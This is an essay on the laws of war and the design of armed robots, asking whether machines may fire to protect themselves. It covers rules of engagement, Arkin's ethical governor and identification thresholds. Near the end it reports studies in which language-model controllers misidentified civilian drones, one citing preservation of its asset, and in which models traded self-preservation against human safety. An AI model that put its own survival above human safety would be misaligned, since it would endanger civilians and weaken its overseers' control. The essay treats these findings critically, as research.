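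A commander may therefore still weigh risks to equipment. British doctrine lets him consider his stocks of weapons and the likely future demand for them, and the HPCR Manual mentions risks to aircraft as well as to crews. But equipment counts because of what it can do. If the army sends a robot instead of soldiers into the house with the five children, the small chance that their father will fight back is no longer a reason to use the missile. In a second version of the case, from the article on the 2015 manual, the danger is that the father will jump out of a window and escape. That danger is the same whether soldiers or robots make the raid, so the commander may still weigh it.

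Having no crew aboard can also change how a court would judge a mistake. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. Soldiers clearing a trench can see which enemies are too badly wounded to fight, so they must take more care than a pilot flying past at high speed. A robot in the trench could give its operators a view more like the soldiers' than the pilot's. An army could try to avoid this stricter standard by keeping its robots at a distance, but that choice would count against it under the duty to verify targets, because it could have looked more closely. Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* notes that the meaning of "feasible" has changed as armies have found new ways to gather information.

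Autonomous weapons make it harder to follow the duty in Article 57 to call off an attack. Schmitt considered this duty especially relevant to drones, since the crew is watching the target and can see a child walk into view. If an autonomous weapon has lost contact with its operators, nobody is watching, so either its designers have to make it recognise such changes or the commander has to limit its area and time of operation so that they are unlikely.

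### Must a state use the machines it has?

American operations centres often watch a targeted person in a crowded area for hours and wait to attack until he is away from civilians. Schmitt wrote that if a drone makes this possible and using one is militarily feasible, the law requires the commander to use it instead of a weapon that would kill more civilians. That follows fairly directly from the duty to choose the least harmful feasible method. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. An anti-tank weapon that finds its own targets might hit some bulldozers by mistake, but it may still be the most discriminate weapon available for destroying the tanks in the area.

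The duty holds only if the machine is actually safer for civilians. The Red Cross had warned that drone operators might struggle to process large amounts of contradictory information. Schmitt replied that this was speculative at best and wrong in the vast majority of cases. That looks overconfident given Lewis's findings in Afghanistan, where drones did much worse than crewed aircraft, partly because information did not reach the people who needed it. A commander should therefore compare the records of the units and weapons he could use, since a drone's crew may not wait even when the drone can.

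Whether a precaution is "feasible" also depends on what equipment is available, so a commander with only one suitable drone may save it for the operation where it would spare the most people.

It is much less clear whether a state has to buy safer machines. The book *Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* lists a possible obligation to use accurate but expensive weapons among the proportionality rule's many unsettled questions. A duty to buy them would be heavier for rich states than for poor ones, and it would be hard to enforce because a government can always say it needed the money for something else. A duty to use machines the state already owns is easier to defend, because the state has already paid for them and its commanders know what they can do.

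### Care on the move

Most of Article 57 concerns attacks, but an army can endanger civilians without attacking anyone. Suppose a driverless supply truck detects an ambush and escapes by speeding through a market. It has not fired a weapon, so the precautions for attacks do not apply. The legal scholars Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja argued on an ICRC blog in 2018 that the duty of constant care still applies, though this was their own view, not the ICRC's.

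Jenks and Liivoja relied on the wording of the article. Its first paragraph refers to "military operations", while the later paragraphs refer to "attacks". The Red Cross's commentary takes "military operations" to include any movement or manoeuvre that armed forces make with a view to combat. Some lawyers treat the first paragraph as an introduction with no legal force of its own. Jenks and Liivoja answered that it says care "shall be taken", which is the language of obligation. Their reading seems right, because if the duty applied only to attacks, it would add very little to the paragraphs that follow.

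Jenks and Liivoja thought that, in practice, a state would have to design and use autonomous vehicles with civilians' safety in mind. A driverless truck should avoid hitting people and buildings, and a drone should not crash into a house when it loses its radio link. If autonomous vehicles became less likely to hit civilians than remotely piloted ones, states that had them might be obliged to use them. They also worried that a future treaty could restrict some autonomous functions while the Protocol required others.

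The duty of constant care is vague, and a court would probably find it harder to apply than the rules on attacks. But it covers several ways a machine could harm people while avoiding its own loss that those rules miss. Besides speeding through a market, a vehicle might park against the wall of a school so that the enemy hesitates to fire, or force cars off the road to keep them at a distance. Parking against the school would also break a separate rule against using civilians as shields if the army meant the school to protect the vehicle.

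### What American forces may defend

When forces are not attacking a target they have already identified as military, they often rely on self-defence. The United States publishes part of its standing rules on the subject. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a handbook for American military lawyers, explains the main terms:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Hostile act | An attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people or property that it has designated for protection |
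| Hostile intent | The threat of an imminent use of such force |
| Unit self-defence | A commander's right and duty to defend the unit, and other American forces nearby, against a hostile act or hostile intent |

Under the rules, using force to stop American forces from doing their job, such as recovering vital government property, also counts as a hostile act. American forces may respond with all necessary means. They should try to calm the situation if there is time, but they do not have to. They should use no more force than they need to respond decisively.

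The published definitions do not mention uncrewed systems. A lawyer could argue that they cover a drone as part of "US forces", as designated property, or as something the unit needs for its mission. But individual self-defence belongs to "military members", and a robot is not one. The most natural reading is that a robot has no right to defend itself, but that its commander may sometimes have the authority to protect it.

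Just Security says these rules were last updated in 2005. They were still the baseline in March 2026, according to *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026). That month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised that there would be no "stupid rules of engagement" in the American operation against Iran. Human Rights Watch answered in *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) that such rules must always accord with the laws of war, and that he had already weakened the offices meant to ensure this. In June, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, sent his commanders a memo about their duty to protect civilians. His spokesman told Breaking Defense that it was a general reminder (*In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians*, 2026).

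Hegseth's remark does not change Article 57 or the written definitions, though it could affect how boldly officers interpret them. Neither man's statement settled what a force may do to protect an empty machine. A rule on this specific to autonomous weapons would also have to specify which weapons it covered. The Pentagon has an official definition, but Tan (2026) wrote in July in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what the term means.

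### May a drone fire at a radar that is tracking it?

If a fire-control radar, which an anti-aircraft crew uses to aim its missiles, locks onto an American jet, the pilot may have the right to destroy the radar in self-defence before a missile arrives. In *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense*, Lin (2016) asked whether a drone's operator would have the same authority. He took no position and thought the answer would depend on the circumstances.

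The law's requirements depend most on whether the two sides are already at war. In a war, an enemy anti-aircraft radar is a lawful target whether or not it is tracking anything. The attacker does not need to claim self-defence, but must respect proportionality and take feasible precautions to protect any civilians nearby.

Outside a war, the operator would be killing the radar's crew to save a machine, and might start a war. The rules allow only necessary force, and a drone has alternatives that a jet may not. It can turn away, and if it is too slow to escape, nobody dies when the missile hits it. The case for firing is stronger if the drone is guarding a ship, because the people on the ship would be exposed without it. A commander could still defend a drone under this reasoning, but not simply by applying the rule for a pilot.

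International law also limits how a state may respond to the loss of a drone. Under the UN Charter, states may use force in self-defence against an "armed attack". *Disruptive Technology and the Future of International Law* questions whether destroying an uncrewed system always qualifies, because in *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms* the International Court of Justice refused to treat every unlawful use of force as an armed attack. Even if the destruction of a drone qualifies, the response must be necessary and proportionate. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Donald Trump said that he had called off a strike expected to kill about 150 people because it was out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. His decision was political rather than legal, but it suggests that governments distinguish between losing people and losing equipment.

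### Uncrewed vessels

In December 2016, an American survey ship, the USNS Bowditch, was recovering an underwater drone off the Philippines when the crew of a Chinese warship launched a small boat and took it. The American crew radioed to ask for it back, but the warship sailed away. Beichter (2019) used this and later incidents in *The Navy Needs Unmanned Rules of Engagement* to argue that the lack of clear rules for defending uncrewed craft puts forces at risk and can make a confrontation worse.

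Under the rules, the Chinese crew seem to have committed a hostile act by interfering with the recovery of American government property, if the drone was "vital" and taking it amounted to force. Yet few people would think that the Americans should have shot the sailors in the small boat. China returned the drone within a week, after a diplomatic protest. Beichter is right that crews need clearer orders, but they should probably be ordered to let some machines be taken.

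The legal status of uncrewed vessels is also uncertain. Schmitt and Goddard asked whether they have sovereign immunity, which protects government ships from seizure by other states. Imura writes that their status under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea depends heavily on whether a navy operates them as warships, other government vessels or accessories to ordinary warships. Under the convention, a warship has a crew under military discipline, which an empty boat lacks unless its remote operators count. According to Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, the US Navy still has to determine whether such craft are ships or vessels at all. Even a clear answer would not settle how much force a navy may use to protect them. Seizing an immune vessel is unlawful, but that alone does not entitle its owner to kill the people who take it.

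### An enemy fighter or a stranger?

In a war, the law lets an army shoot an enemy fighter who is not surrendering or out of action, even if he threatens no one at that moment. American rules distinguish this authority from self-defence. Once the government has declared a force hostile, troops may attack its members for belonging to it. Otherwise they must wait until someone commits a hostile act or shows hostile intent. Corn described how these two kinds of authority get blurred, which matters more with a robot because a claim of self-defence can hide the fact that nobody's life was in danger.

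Suppose a robot guards a road at night and a man crouches beside it with a bag. He may be an enemy fighter with a mine, a local man looking for scrap metal, or someone who is just curious. If he is a known fighter, the army may shoot him whether or not the robot is in danger.

A civilian who plants a mine for the enemy loses his protection from attack while he does it. The Red Cross's test, which Schmitt describes, has three parts. The act must be likely to harm the other side's military capacity or operations, or to harm protected people or objects. It must cause that harm directly and be connected to the conflict. Blowing up a military robot for the enemy would meet all three parts, even with nobody aboard. A thief who removes the robot's battery to sell may well do the army some harm, but he is probably not taking part in the war.

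The robot's operators do not know which of these men they are looking at. While in doubt, they must treat him as a civilian and do everything feasible to find out more. If soldiers were sleeping beside the robot, waiting could kill them, and what he seemed to be doing might justify firing. When only the robot is in danger, it is feasible to switch on a light, shout a warning, drive away or keep watching. The operators may learn that he has a mine only a second before it goes off, but the army would then lose equipment, whereas firing on a wrong guess would kill a man who was looking for scrap.

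American rules let a commander restrict self-defence by individual members of his unit, but they also require him to defend the unit. If a robot counts as part of the unit, someone could argue that he breaches that duty by ordering it never to fire on strangers merely to protect itself. The Pentagon could remove the doubt by stating that commanders may choose to lose uncrewed equipment.

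## How could a machine be set to put civilians before itself?

Commanders may be allowed to sacrifice a machine, but someone still has to write that choice into its software or its orders. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argued that armed robots do not need self-preservation as a main drive, "if at all". He reasoned that a commander could sacrifice a robot without hesitation, so it would never need to shoot first at someone it had not identified.

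In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan wrote that robots "can and should value civilian lives above their own continued existence". Under their proposal, nobody could excuse civilian deaths by saying a robot was defending itself. A robot could still kill civilians incidentally while attacking a lawful target, as the doctrine of double effect allows, and it could fire to defend soldiers. They admitted that nothing guarantees armies will build robots this way.

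Arkin (2015) added that robots could take far more risk than soldiers to find out whether someone is hostile, following the principle "First do no harm". He wanted to limit them to narrow missions in wars between states, such as clearing rooms or guarding a demilitarised zone, and to keep them out of counterinsurgencies. That would exclude many of the checkpoints and farmhouses where risking a machine could spare the most people. He also supported a moratorium on such weapons until researchers had worked out whether they would save civilians.

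### The ethical governor

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a program that sits between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. The name comes from the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine within safe limits. Whenever the main software proposes an attack, the governor approves, changes or blocks it.

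The governor applies two sets of rules, prohibitions and obligations. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and include a ban on attacking hospitals. Obligations come from the mission's rules of engagement, and might require the robot to attack enemy convoys. The laws of war are stored in a long-term memory that nobody can change without two-key permission, while the mission's rules are stored in a short-term memory.

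The checks run in this order:

1. Is the robot sure enough of what the target is? Its sensors and software give each possible target a certainty score, which must exceed an identification threshold set before the mission.
2. Would the attack break any prohibition?
3. Does at least one obligation require the attack? Being lawful is not enough.
4. Which weapon should the robot use, and from where should it release it?

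In the last step, the governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It tries every release position that would work, rejects those that break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the lowest expected harm. If that harm is too high given the target's importance, it repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes this test, it blocks the attack.

A table sets how much harm is too much. The values are hypothetical, and the categories of harm have no numbers attached.

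| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

### The convoy scenario

In one simulated test, a drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs finds an enemy convoy. There is a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The convoy has a military necessity of 2, so the governor may allow only low collateral damage.

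The drone has identified the convoy. An obligation requires an attack and no prohibition rules out every attack, so the governor begins its search. In the invented weapon data, a bomb has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy, a Hellfire 20% and a chain gun 2%, so the governor starts with the bomb. The bomb damages buildings within 500 feet but can kill fighters within 1,000 feet, so it does not have to land on the convoy.

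Suppose the hospital is 400 feet west of the convoy. (The distances are made up for this example.) A bomb dropped on the convoy would damage the hospital, but one dropped 200 feet further east would spare it and still destroy the convoy. In the test, the governor found a position that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it approved the attack.

This result has two weaknesses. According to the same weapon data, the bomb can hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away, so sparing the hospital building does not necessarily spare the patients. The governor also stops at the first weapon that causes acceptable harm, so it never tried the Hellfire, which endangers civilians only within 20 feet. Four Hellfires would have a 59% chance of destroying the convoy (1 − 0.8⁴), if each missile's chance is independent of the others. A commander might reasonably accept 59% instead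 of 90% to spare the taxi, but because of the search order, nobody compares the two options.

### What the governor does about the robot's own survival

The governor's calculation of harm counts structural damage and casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly forces. It has no stated term for the loss of the robot, so in this part of the design the robot's survival has a weight of zero, as Arkin proposed. The governor would choose the release position that best protected civilians even if that position were within range of enemy guns.

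But a machine without the term could still act to preserve itself. The governor checks only attacks. The main software controls where the machine flies, and its designers could make the machine stay high up, where it is safe but sees people poorly. Officers could also reintroduce self-preservation with an obligation such as "return fire when fired upon".

A safer design would add a prohibition on any attack whose only purpose is to save equipment. Because the governor checks prohibitions before obligations, an order to return fire could not override this prohibition. Storing it with the laws of war would also stop an officer from quietly deleting it before a mission.

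The tests provide little evidence about Arkin's larger claim. They took place only in simulation, and in both published scenarios the drone had already identified the enemy with confidence. (In the other scenario, the governor blocked an attack on fighters at a funeral because they were in a cemetery.) Neither scenario's description includes any danger to the drone. Arkin and colleagues called accurate identification a major assumption of their research, and Arkin listed telling fighters from civilians among the "daunting problems remaining".

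### How sure must a machine be before it fires to save itself?

Suppose someone approaches a machine that has no people nearby to protect. Four quantities matter:

- p is the chance that the person is an attacker.
- q is the chance that an attacker, if left alone, destroys the machine.
- H is the harm of losing the machine.
- C is the harm of killing a civilian.

Assume for now that firing always works and that an attacker's death has no weight. If the machine holds its fire, the expected harm is p × q × H, because the army loses the machine only if the person is an attacker and succeeds. If the machine fires, the expected harm is (1 − p) × C, because the person may be a civilian. Firing is better only if (1 − p)C is less than pqH, which means that

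p > C ÷ (C + qH)

The table shows this threshold when an attacker has an even chance of success (q = 0.5).

| Harm of losing the machine | Identification threshold | Chance of killing a civilian at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Same as killing a civilian (H = C) | 0.67 | 1 in 3 |
| One tenth as bad (H = C/10) | 0.95 | 1 in 21 |
| One hundredth as bad (H = C/100) | 0.995 | 1 in 201 |

Replaceable machines belong near the bottom of the table or below it. At the earlier figure of $5 million per life saved, losing a $200,000 robot would be a twenty-fifth as bad as killing a civilian, and the threshold would be 0.98. The threshold for a $1,000 quadcopter would be 0.9999.

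The chances in real encounters can be far lower than this. In the imaginary checkpoint example, only one of the 50 cars still coming after three seconds carried a bomb. That makes p = 0.02, so a robot alone at the barrier should not fire even if losing it were as bad as killing a civilian.

Both simplifying assumptions make firing look better than it is. If shots stop an attacker only half the time (q = 0.5) but would still kill a civilian, the 0.95 threshold rises to about 0.976. Giving some weight to the attacker's death makes a bigger difference. If the harm of killing an attacker is at least q × H, firing is never better, however certain the machine is. With q = 0.5 and H = C/100, this is true once an attacker's life counts for at least 1/200 as much as a civilian's.

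The formula also assumes that the only alternative to firing is doing nothing. If the machine can cut an attacker's chance of success from 50% to 5% by driving away, the threshold rises from 0.95 to 0.995.

The threshold can fall sharply when the machine is protecting people. Suppose an attacker who destroys the machine would go on to kill two soldiers on average. If their lives count the same as a civilian's, H is at least 2C and the threshold drops to 0.5 or lower. This may be justified if the soldiers really are in danger, but a false belief that they are would lower the threshold just as much. The Predator crew in Uruzgan treated vehicles 12 kilometres from American troops as an urgent threat.

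### Can enough equipment outweigh a life?

Someone who believes that civilians have a right not to be killed may reject this formula however high the threshold is. If H = C/100, a policy of firing at the threshold kills one civilian for every 100 machines it saves, which is an even trade under the formula.

The problem gets worse as machines become more expensive. If a life is valued at $5 million, a $5 million vehicle has H = C, and the formula would let it fire at someone with nearly a one-in-three chance of being harmless. An army could therefore gain more permission to shoot people by buying more expensive equipment, which seems plainly wrong.

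Arkin and colleagues quote Walzer's view that the rights behind the laws of war "cannot be eroded or undercut". Walzer thought a leader might have to override them in the face of imminent catastrophe, but the rights would still stand and the leader would bear the guilt. Losing a replaceable robot is nowhere near such a catastrophe. Arkin's group wanted robots to obey the laws of war strictly, and only a human could override them, after explicitly accepting responsibility.

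A defender of the formula could answer that people already risk innocent lives to protect or move property. A haulage company sends lorries through towns knowing that one may eventually kill a pedestrian. If rights ruled out every such risk, the lorries would have to stop, and a robot could never fire at anyone, even to save a child.

But a lorry driver does not aim at anybody, and pedestrians benefit from the goods that lorries bring. A robot that fires to save itself aims at a particular person, who gains nothing if the robot is wrong. The rights-based objection is therefore convincing against shooting people to save equipment, but weaker against smaller risks, such as letting a robot escape quickly along an almost empty road.

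For cheap machines, the two approaches lead to nearly the same rule, because weighing lives against equipment produces a threshold so high that engineers would struggle to show that any machine met it.

### Why a high threshold may not protect anyone

A threshold of 0.995 is useful only if a machine that reports 99.5% confidence is right 99.5% of the time. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) calls a detector calibrated when its scores match how often it is correct, and adds that calibration often fails when conditions differ from those in training.

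A detector's scores can become unreliable when it is moved, because attackers are more common in some places than others. Suppose engineers calibrate a detector at a base where half the people who approach are attackers, and 99% of those who score 0.99 are attackers. The army then moves it to a market road where one person in 1,000 is an attacker. Even if attackers and civilians look just as they did before, only about 9% of the people who score 0.99 there are attackers.

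Weather causes a different problem. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes two studies in which designers set object detectors' thresholds on familiar data and then used those thresholds in new conditions. Neither approach could guarantee how many objects a detector would miss. In tests with fog, the detector got worse at locating objects. Recalibrating its scores made them more trustworthy, so recalibration can warn operators when the machine is detecting objects poorly, but it cannot improve the detection itself.

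Even a high confidence threshold can fail to block any errors if a model is highly confident in every answer. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) tested a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B compressed to run on modest hardware. It answered 2,000 questions about images with a confidence of about 0.999 each time, but only 55.6% of its answers were right. A threshold of 0.995 would have let through every wrong answer. Erol noted that the method used to calculate confidence may partly explain the result. The model was answering general questions, not picking targets, but an army that relied on such a score would have no safeguard against its errors.

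Some newer models are much better calibrated. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most of the models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points, while the leading models tested in July were nearly calibrated. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. But these figures are averages over many answers, and a weapon with a high confidence threshold acts only on the most confident ones. Even among the July models, confidence was at most 12.4 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

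Adding a separate measure of uncertainty does not necessarily help. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested such a measure in systems that detect drones. The test was how well it separated wrong detections from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The measure reached about 0.96 over all detections, mostly because many errors were easy to spot. Among confident detections, which are the ones a weapon would act on, it reached 0.82, slightly worse than the 0.87 for the detector's ordinary score.

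A very high threshold is also hard to test. To be 95% sure that a machine is wrong less than 0.5% of the time, engineers need about 600 trials in a row without an error. For the quadcopter's threshold of 0.9999, they need about 30,000. They would have to repeat the trials at night, in fog and in each new region. It is much easier to check that a machine never fires to save itself.

### What else the machine could do

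Firing is only one way for a machine to avoid being destroyed. Suppose 1,000 people approach a robot guarding a road, and 20 of them want to destroy it. If the robot does nothing, each attacker has a 50% chance of destroying it. A warning turns back 95% of the 980 civilians but none of the attackers. If the robot then drives away, each attacker's chance falls to 10%. The army replaces any robot it loses.

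| Setting | Civilians killed | Robots lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at everyone who approaches | 980 | 0 |
| Warn, then fire at anyone who keeps coming | 49 | 0 |
| Warn, then drive away | 0 | 2 |
| Stay and never fire | 0 | 10 |

Warning people and then firing kills 49 more civilians than driving away, and saves two robots. It may sound reasonable because soldiers at checkpoints do the same.

The simplest setting is a rule that the machine never fires to save itself, because it then does not have to judge who is an attacker. The rule should also cover escapes that endanger civilians, such as speeding through a crowd. Its main drawback is that enemies may learn to exploit it.

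Arkin's version also lets the machine fire to protect people. Whoever writes the order has to specify which people, because almost any military robot protects someone eventually. A driverless truck carrying ammunition, for instance, helps soldiers who may need the ammunition next week. If that counted as protecting people, the truck could fire at anyone who threatened it. A sensible limit would allow firing only when a particular person is about to be hurt and the machine has no safer way to prevent it.

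Retreating does little harm if the machine is only watching a road, but it may expose people to danger if the machine is guarding them. Retreating may not save the machine either. *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (2025) points out that a damaged system can fail on the way home, so turning back may be pointless if it takes longer than finishing the mission.

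People may also misunderstand a robot that backs away. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023), a study of American law and robots in public places, cites a case in which a man kicked another man and then stepped back. A court held that this had restored his right to defend himself, because people understand stepping back as leaving the fight. People have no such shared understanding of what robots do, so a frightened civilian may keep hitting one that is trying to withdraw.

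A robot can flash lights or play a message in the local language without exposing a soldier, but people may miss or misunderstand the warning, as drivers did at checkpoints. Failing to respond is therefore weak evidence that a person is hostile. Waiting helps only if the machine or its operators are likely to learn something new, such as whether the person puts down a bag or walks past.

Moving closer often gives a machine a better view, but it can provoke the hostile behaviour the machine is watching for. Zhu and colleagues imagine a tired person walking home at night with a robot following quietly behind, who could reasonably feel threatened and attack it. In American law, they write, the robot is property with no right to preserve itself, so destroying it may be justified even when the threat to the person is fairly small. A military robot that treated such an attack as a hostile act might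 kill someone it had frightened. An army should therefore let a robot approach strangers only if the robot cannot fire to protect itself. Zhu and colleagues also recommend that robot makers tell the public that a person's physical well-being always comes before the robot's.

Finally, a machine that cannot escape could disable itself to keep its secrets from the enemy. *Autonomous Strike UAVs for Counterterrorism Missions* (2024) describes a related design, in which a strike drone requests permission to abort and return to base if its chance of completing any task falls below a threshold set for the mission. The design is also meant to keep an adversary from learning the mission's parameters and flight data.

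A captured robot could erase its encryption keys and maps and lock its weapon. An explosive charge would also destroy the hardware, but it might kill whoever was carrying the robot, possibly a child or a scrap dealer. If the robot erases its data by mistake, the army loses only some equipment.

### Planners that put a price on survival

Instead of a fixed rule, engineers can give a machine's survival a number and let its planning software weigh it against other goals. Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *When Information is Worth the Risk*, did this for robots exploring dangerous places. One of the authors works at the US Army Research Laboratory, and another was there when he did this work. In a simple version of their method, the planner chooses the route with the highest value of

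information gained − η × chance of losing the robot

where η is the weight on survival. Suppose a close look gives 3 units of information with a 50% chance of losing the robot, and a distant look gives 1 unit with a 10% chance. The planner switches between them at η = (3 − 1) ÷ (0.5 − 0.1) = 5. If η is below 5, the robot goes closer, and if it is above 5, the robot keeps its distance.

They simulated thousands of runs of 40 trips each on a map with hidden hazards. The last column is worked out from their averages.

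| Planner | Information gained | Robots lost | Robots lost per unit of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores risk | 41.7 | 21.2 | 0.5 |
| Moderate penalty for risk (η = 2) | 38.9 | 16.2 | 0.4 |
| Rejects routes with more than a 35% chance of loss | 8.2 | 10.0 | 1.2 |

The moderate penalty saved about a quarter of the robots and lost only 7% of the information. The strict limit lost most of the information and still lost ten robots, mainly because robots sometimes broke down no matter where they went.

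The hazards did not shoot back and there were no civilians, so these numbers do not carry over to a battlefield. But they suggest that Arkin's "if at all" goes slightly too far. A robot destroyed on the way to a building cannot report who is inside. Giving some weight to the robot's survival can therefore help civilians, as long as this affects only where the robot goes and never gives it a reason to shoot.

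An army can also reduce the need for self-preservation by sending several machines. *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (Gaiewski, Vecherin and colleagues, 2026) describes strategies for surveys by drones that cannot communicate and have to bring their data home. If each drone covers part of the area, they must all return, but if every drone covers the whole area by a different route, only one must return.

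Suppose four drones split the area and each has a 90% chance of returning. The survey succeeds only if all four return, which happens 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. If each drone covers the whole area, the longer route might cut its chance of returning to 70%, but the survey succeeds if any one returns, which happens 1 − 0.3⁴ = 99% of the time. The army will probably lose more drones this way, but no single drone has to survive, which removes one of the better reasons for letting a drone protect itself.

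Engineers can give each machine its own value when some matter more than others. *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (Butler, Certório and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule from biology about when animals make sacrifices for their relatives. If a scout has a value of 1 and a supply robot has a value of 5, the scout's planner counts a benefit to the supply robot five times as heavily as a cost to the scout. In simulations, lower-valued robots took on more of the risk, and the team still explored about as much of the map. The researchers also tried the method on small wheeled robots.

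An army would do better to forbid plans that put civilians in danger to save machines, and to use this scheme's values only to divide the remaining risk among the machines. If it instead added civilians to the scheme as team members with a very high but finite value, enough robots could again outweigh a person.

The setting is harder to predict when a language model controls the machines. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026) tested several models directing four simulated robots that defended an area against intruders. The models could sacrifice one robot to stop an intruder quickly, or use at least two to capture it without losing any. Given the same choice of roles, Llama 3.3 70B mostly sacrificed robots, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3 favoured captures. Intruders still broke through Llama's defence more often than through any other model's.

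In a second experiment, some of the contacts were birds or harmless civilian drones. The models almost never went after birds, but they often mistook the civilian drones for enemies. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent robots after civilian drones 134 times in 80 games. In one case, its stated reason was that capturing the contact would "preserve our asset", so it took the robot's safety into account but still misidentified the target. The simulation was simple, and the error rates may be out of date because stronger models have since come out.

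A model that states the right priority in one situation might also abandon it in another. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tested twelve language models on multiple-choice questions, some of which set an AI's self-preservation against human safety. The models' average brittleness score was 32.4% on all the safety questions and 28.7% on the self-preservation ones, compared with 15.1% on ordinary common-sense questions. Results varied widely between models, and answers to multiple-choice questions may not show how a system would behave in battle.

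An army that uses a language model to plan missions should therefore not rely on the model to consistently put civilians first. It could put the ban on firing to save equipment in a separate program, like Arkin's governor, to check every attack the model proposes. The program would still need information about whether people were in danger, but it would not have to assign a value to a robot.

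## Would armed forces give up machines to spare civilians?

An army will lose some machines if it forbids them to fire to save themselves, flies drones lower to look into a truck, or sends a second robot into a building after losing the first. Whether officers would give such orders probably depends on what the machine costs, how soon they can replace it, and who will blame them for losing it.

### From $500 drones to $30 million ones

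In Ukraine, a small attack drone that explodes on impact costs roughly $500, and a ground robot that carries supplies to the front costs about $10,000 to $20,000. An American Reaper costs about $30 million. The US Air Force has been aiming to buy uncrewed combat jets to fly alongside its fighters for a quarter to a third of the price of an F-35, or very roughly $25 million each.

The table applies these prices to the truck with a 10% chance of carrying six civilians, where a closer look spares 0.48 civilians on average. It assumes that each machine could take that closer look, with a 20% chance of being lost.

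| Machine | Rough price | Expected loss | Cost per civilian spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack drone | $500 | $100 | $210 |
| Ground robot | $15,000 | $3,000 | $6,300 |
| Uncrewed combat jet | $25 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| Reaper | $30 million | $6 million | $12.5 million |

If the army could save a life elsewhere for $5 million, the closer look is well worth its cost with the two cheap machines but too expensive with the other two. The army should use a Reaper for it only if the chance of losing the aircraft is 8% or less.

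A small attack drone is a special case because the army loses it whether or not it hits anything. If the operator sees a child next to the target, he can steer the drone into a field. This wastes $500, which is hardly a reason not to do it. The stronger reasons are that the target may get away and that a platoon with three drones left for the night will have two.

Scarcity can matter more than price when an officer decides whether to risk a Reaper. The Air Force stopped ordering Reapers years ago, so it cannot quickly replace the ones it loses, and it may need the same aircraft to watch over troops the next day. The officer would also have to explain the loss of a $30 million aircraft to investigators, but the deaths of a family may not appear in any report if they died because the aircraft stayed high. These are good reasons for the officer to treat a Reaper much as he would treat a jet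 with a pilot in it.

Commanders accept heavy losses of expensive drones for missions they want done. The Associated Press reported in April 2025 that the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen, had shot down seven US Reaper drones in under six weeks, at a cost of more than $200 million. The United States kept flying them. But it was using them to find and attack the Houthis, so this doesn't show that it would accept the same losses to spare Yemeni civilians.

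The Pentagon has at least once given up a whole weapon partly out of concern about hitting the wrong people. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by the former deputy defense secretary Robert Work, describes a small flying weapon called LOCAAS. It could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack any it recognised. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it, because leaders worried that it would attack something it shouldn't. A radio link to an operator could have solved the problem, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to jam, so the Pentagon gave up the weapon instead of adding the link.

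### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine's defence ministry planned to supply its forces with about 15,000 ground robots in 2025. Most carry ammunition and food forward or bring wounded soldiers back, and some have machine guns or carry explosives. People steer nearly all of them by radio. Drones watch the roads near the front so closely that a robot on a supply run may well not return. Mud, mines and lost radio links stop other robots.

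Units send robots into danger because the alternative is to send soldiers. In November 2025, a Ukrainian medical unit described rescuing a wounded soldier who had been stranded for 33 days. Several attempts had failed before a robot with an armoured capsule reached him. It hit a mine on the way and kept going on a damaged wheel. Even if the unit had lost five robots at $20,000 each, the rescue would have cost $100,000, which few people would think too much to save one man. But he was a soldier on the unit's own side, so the rescue doesn't show that a unit would accept the same losses for civilians.

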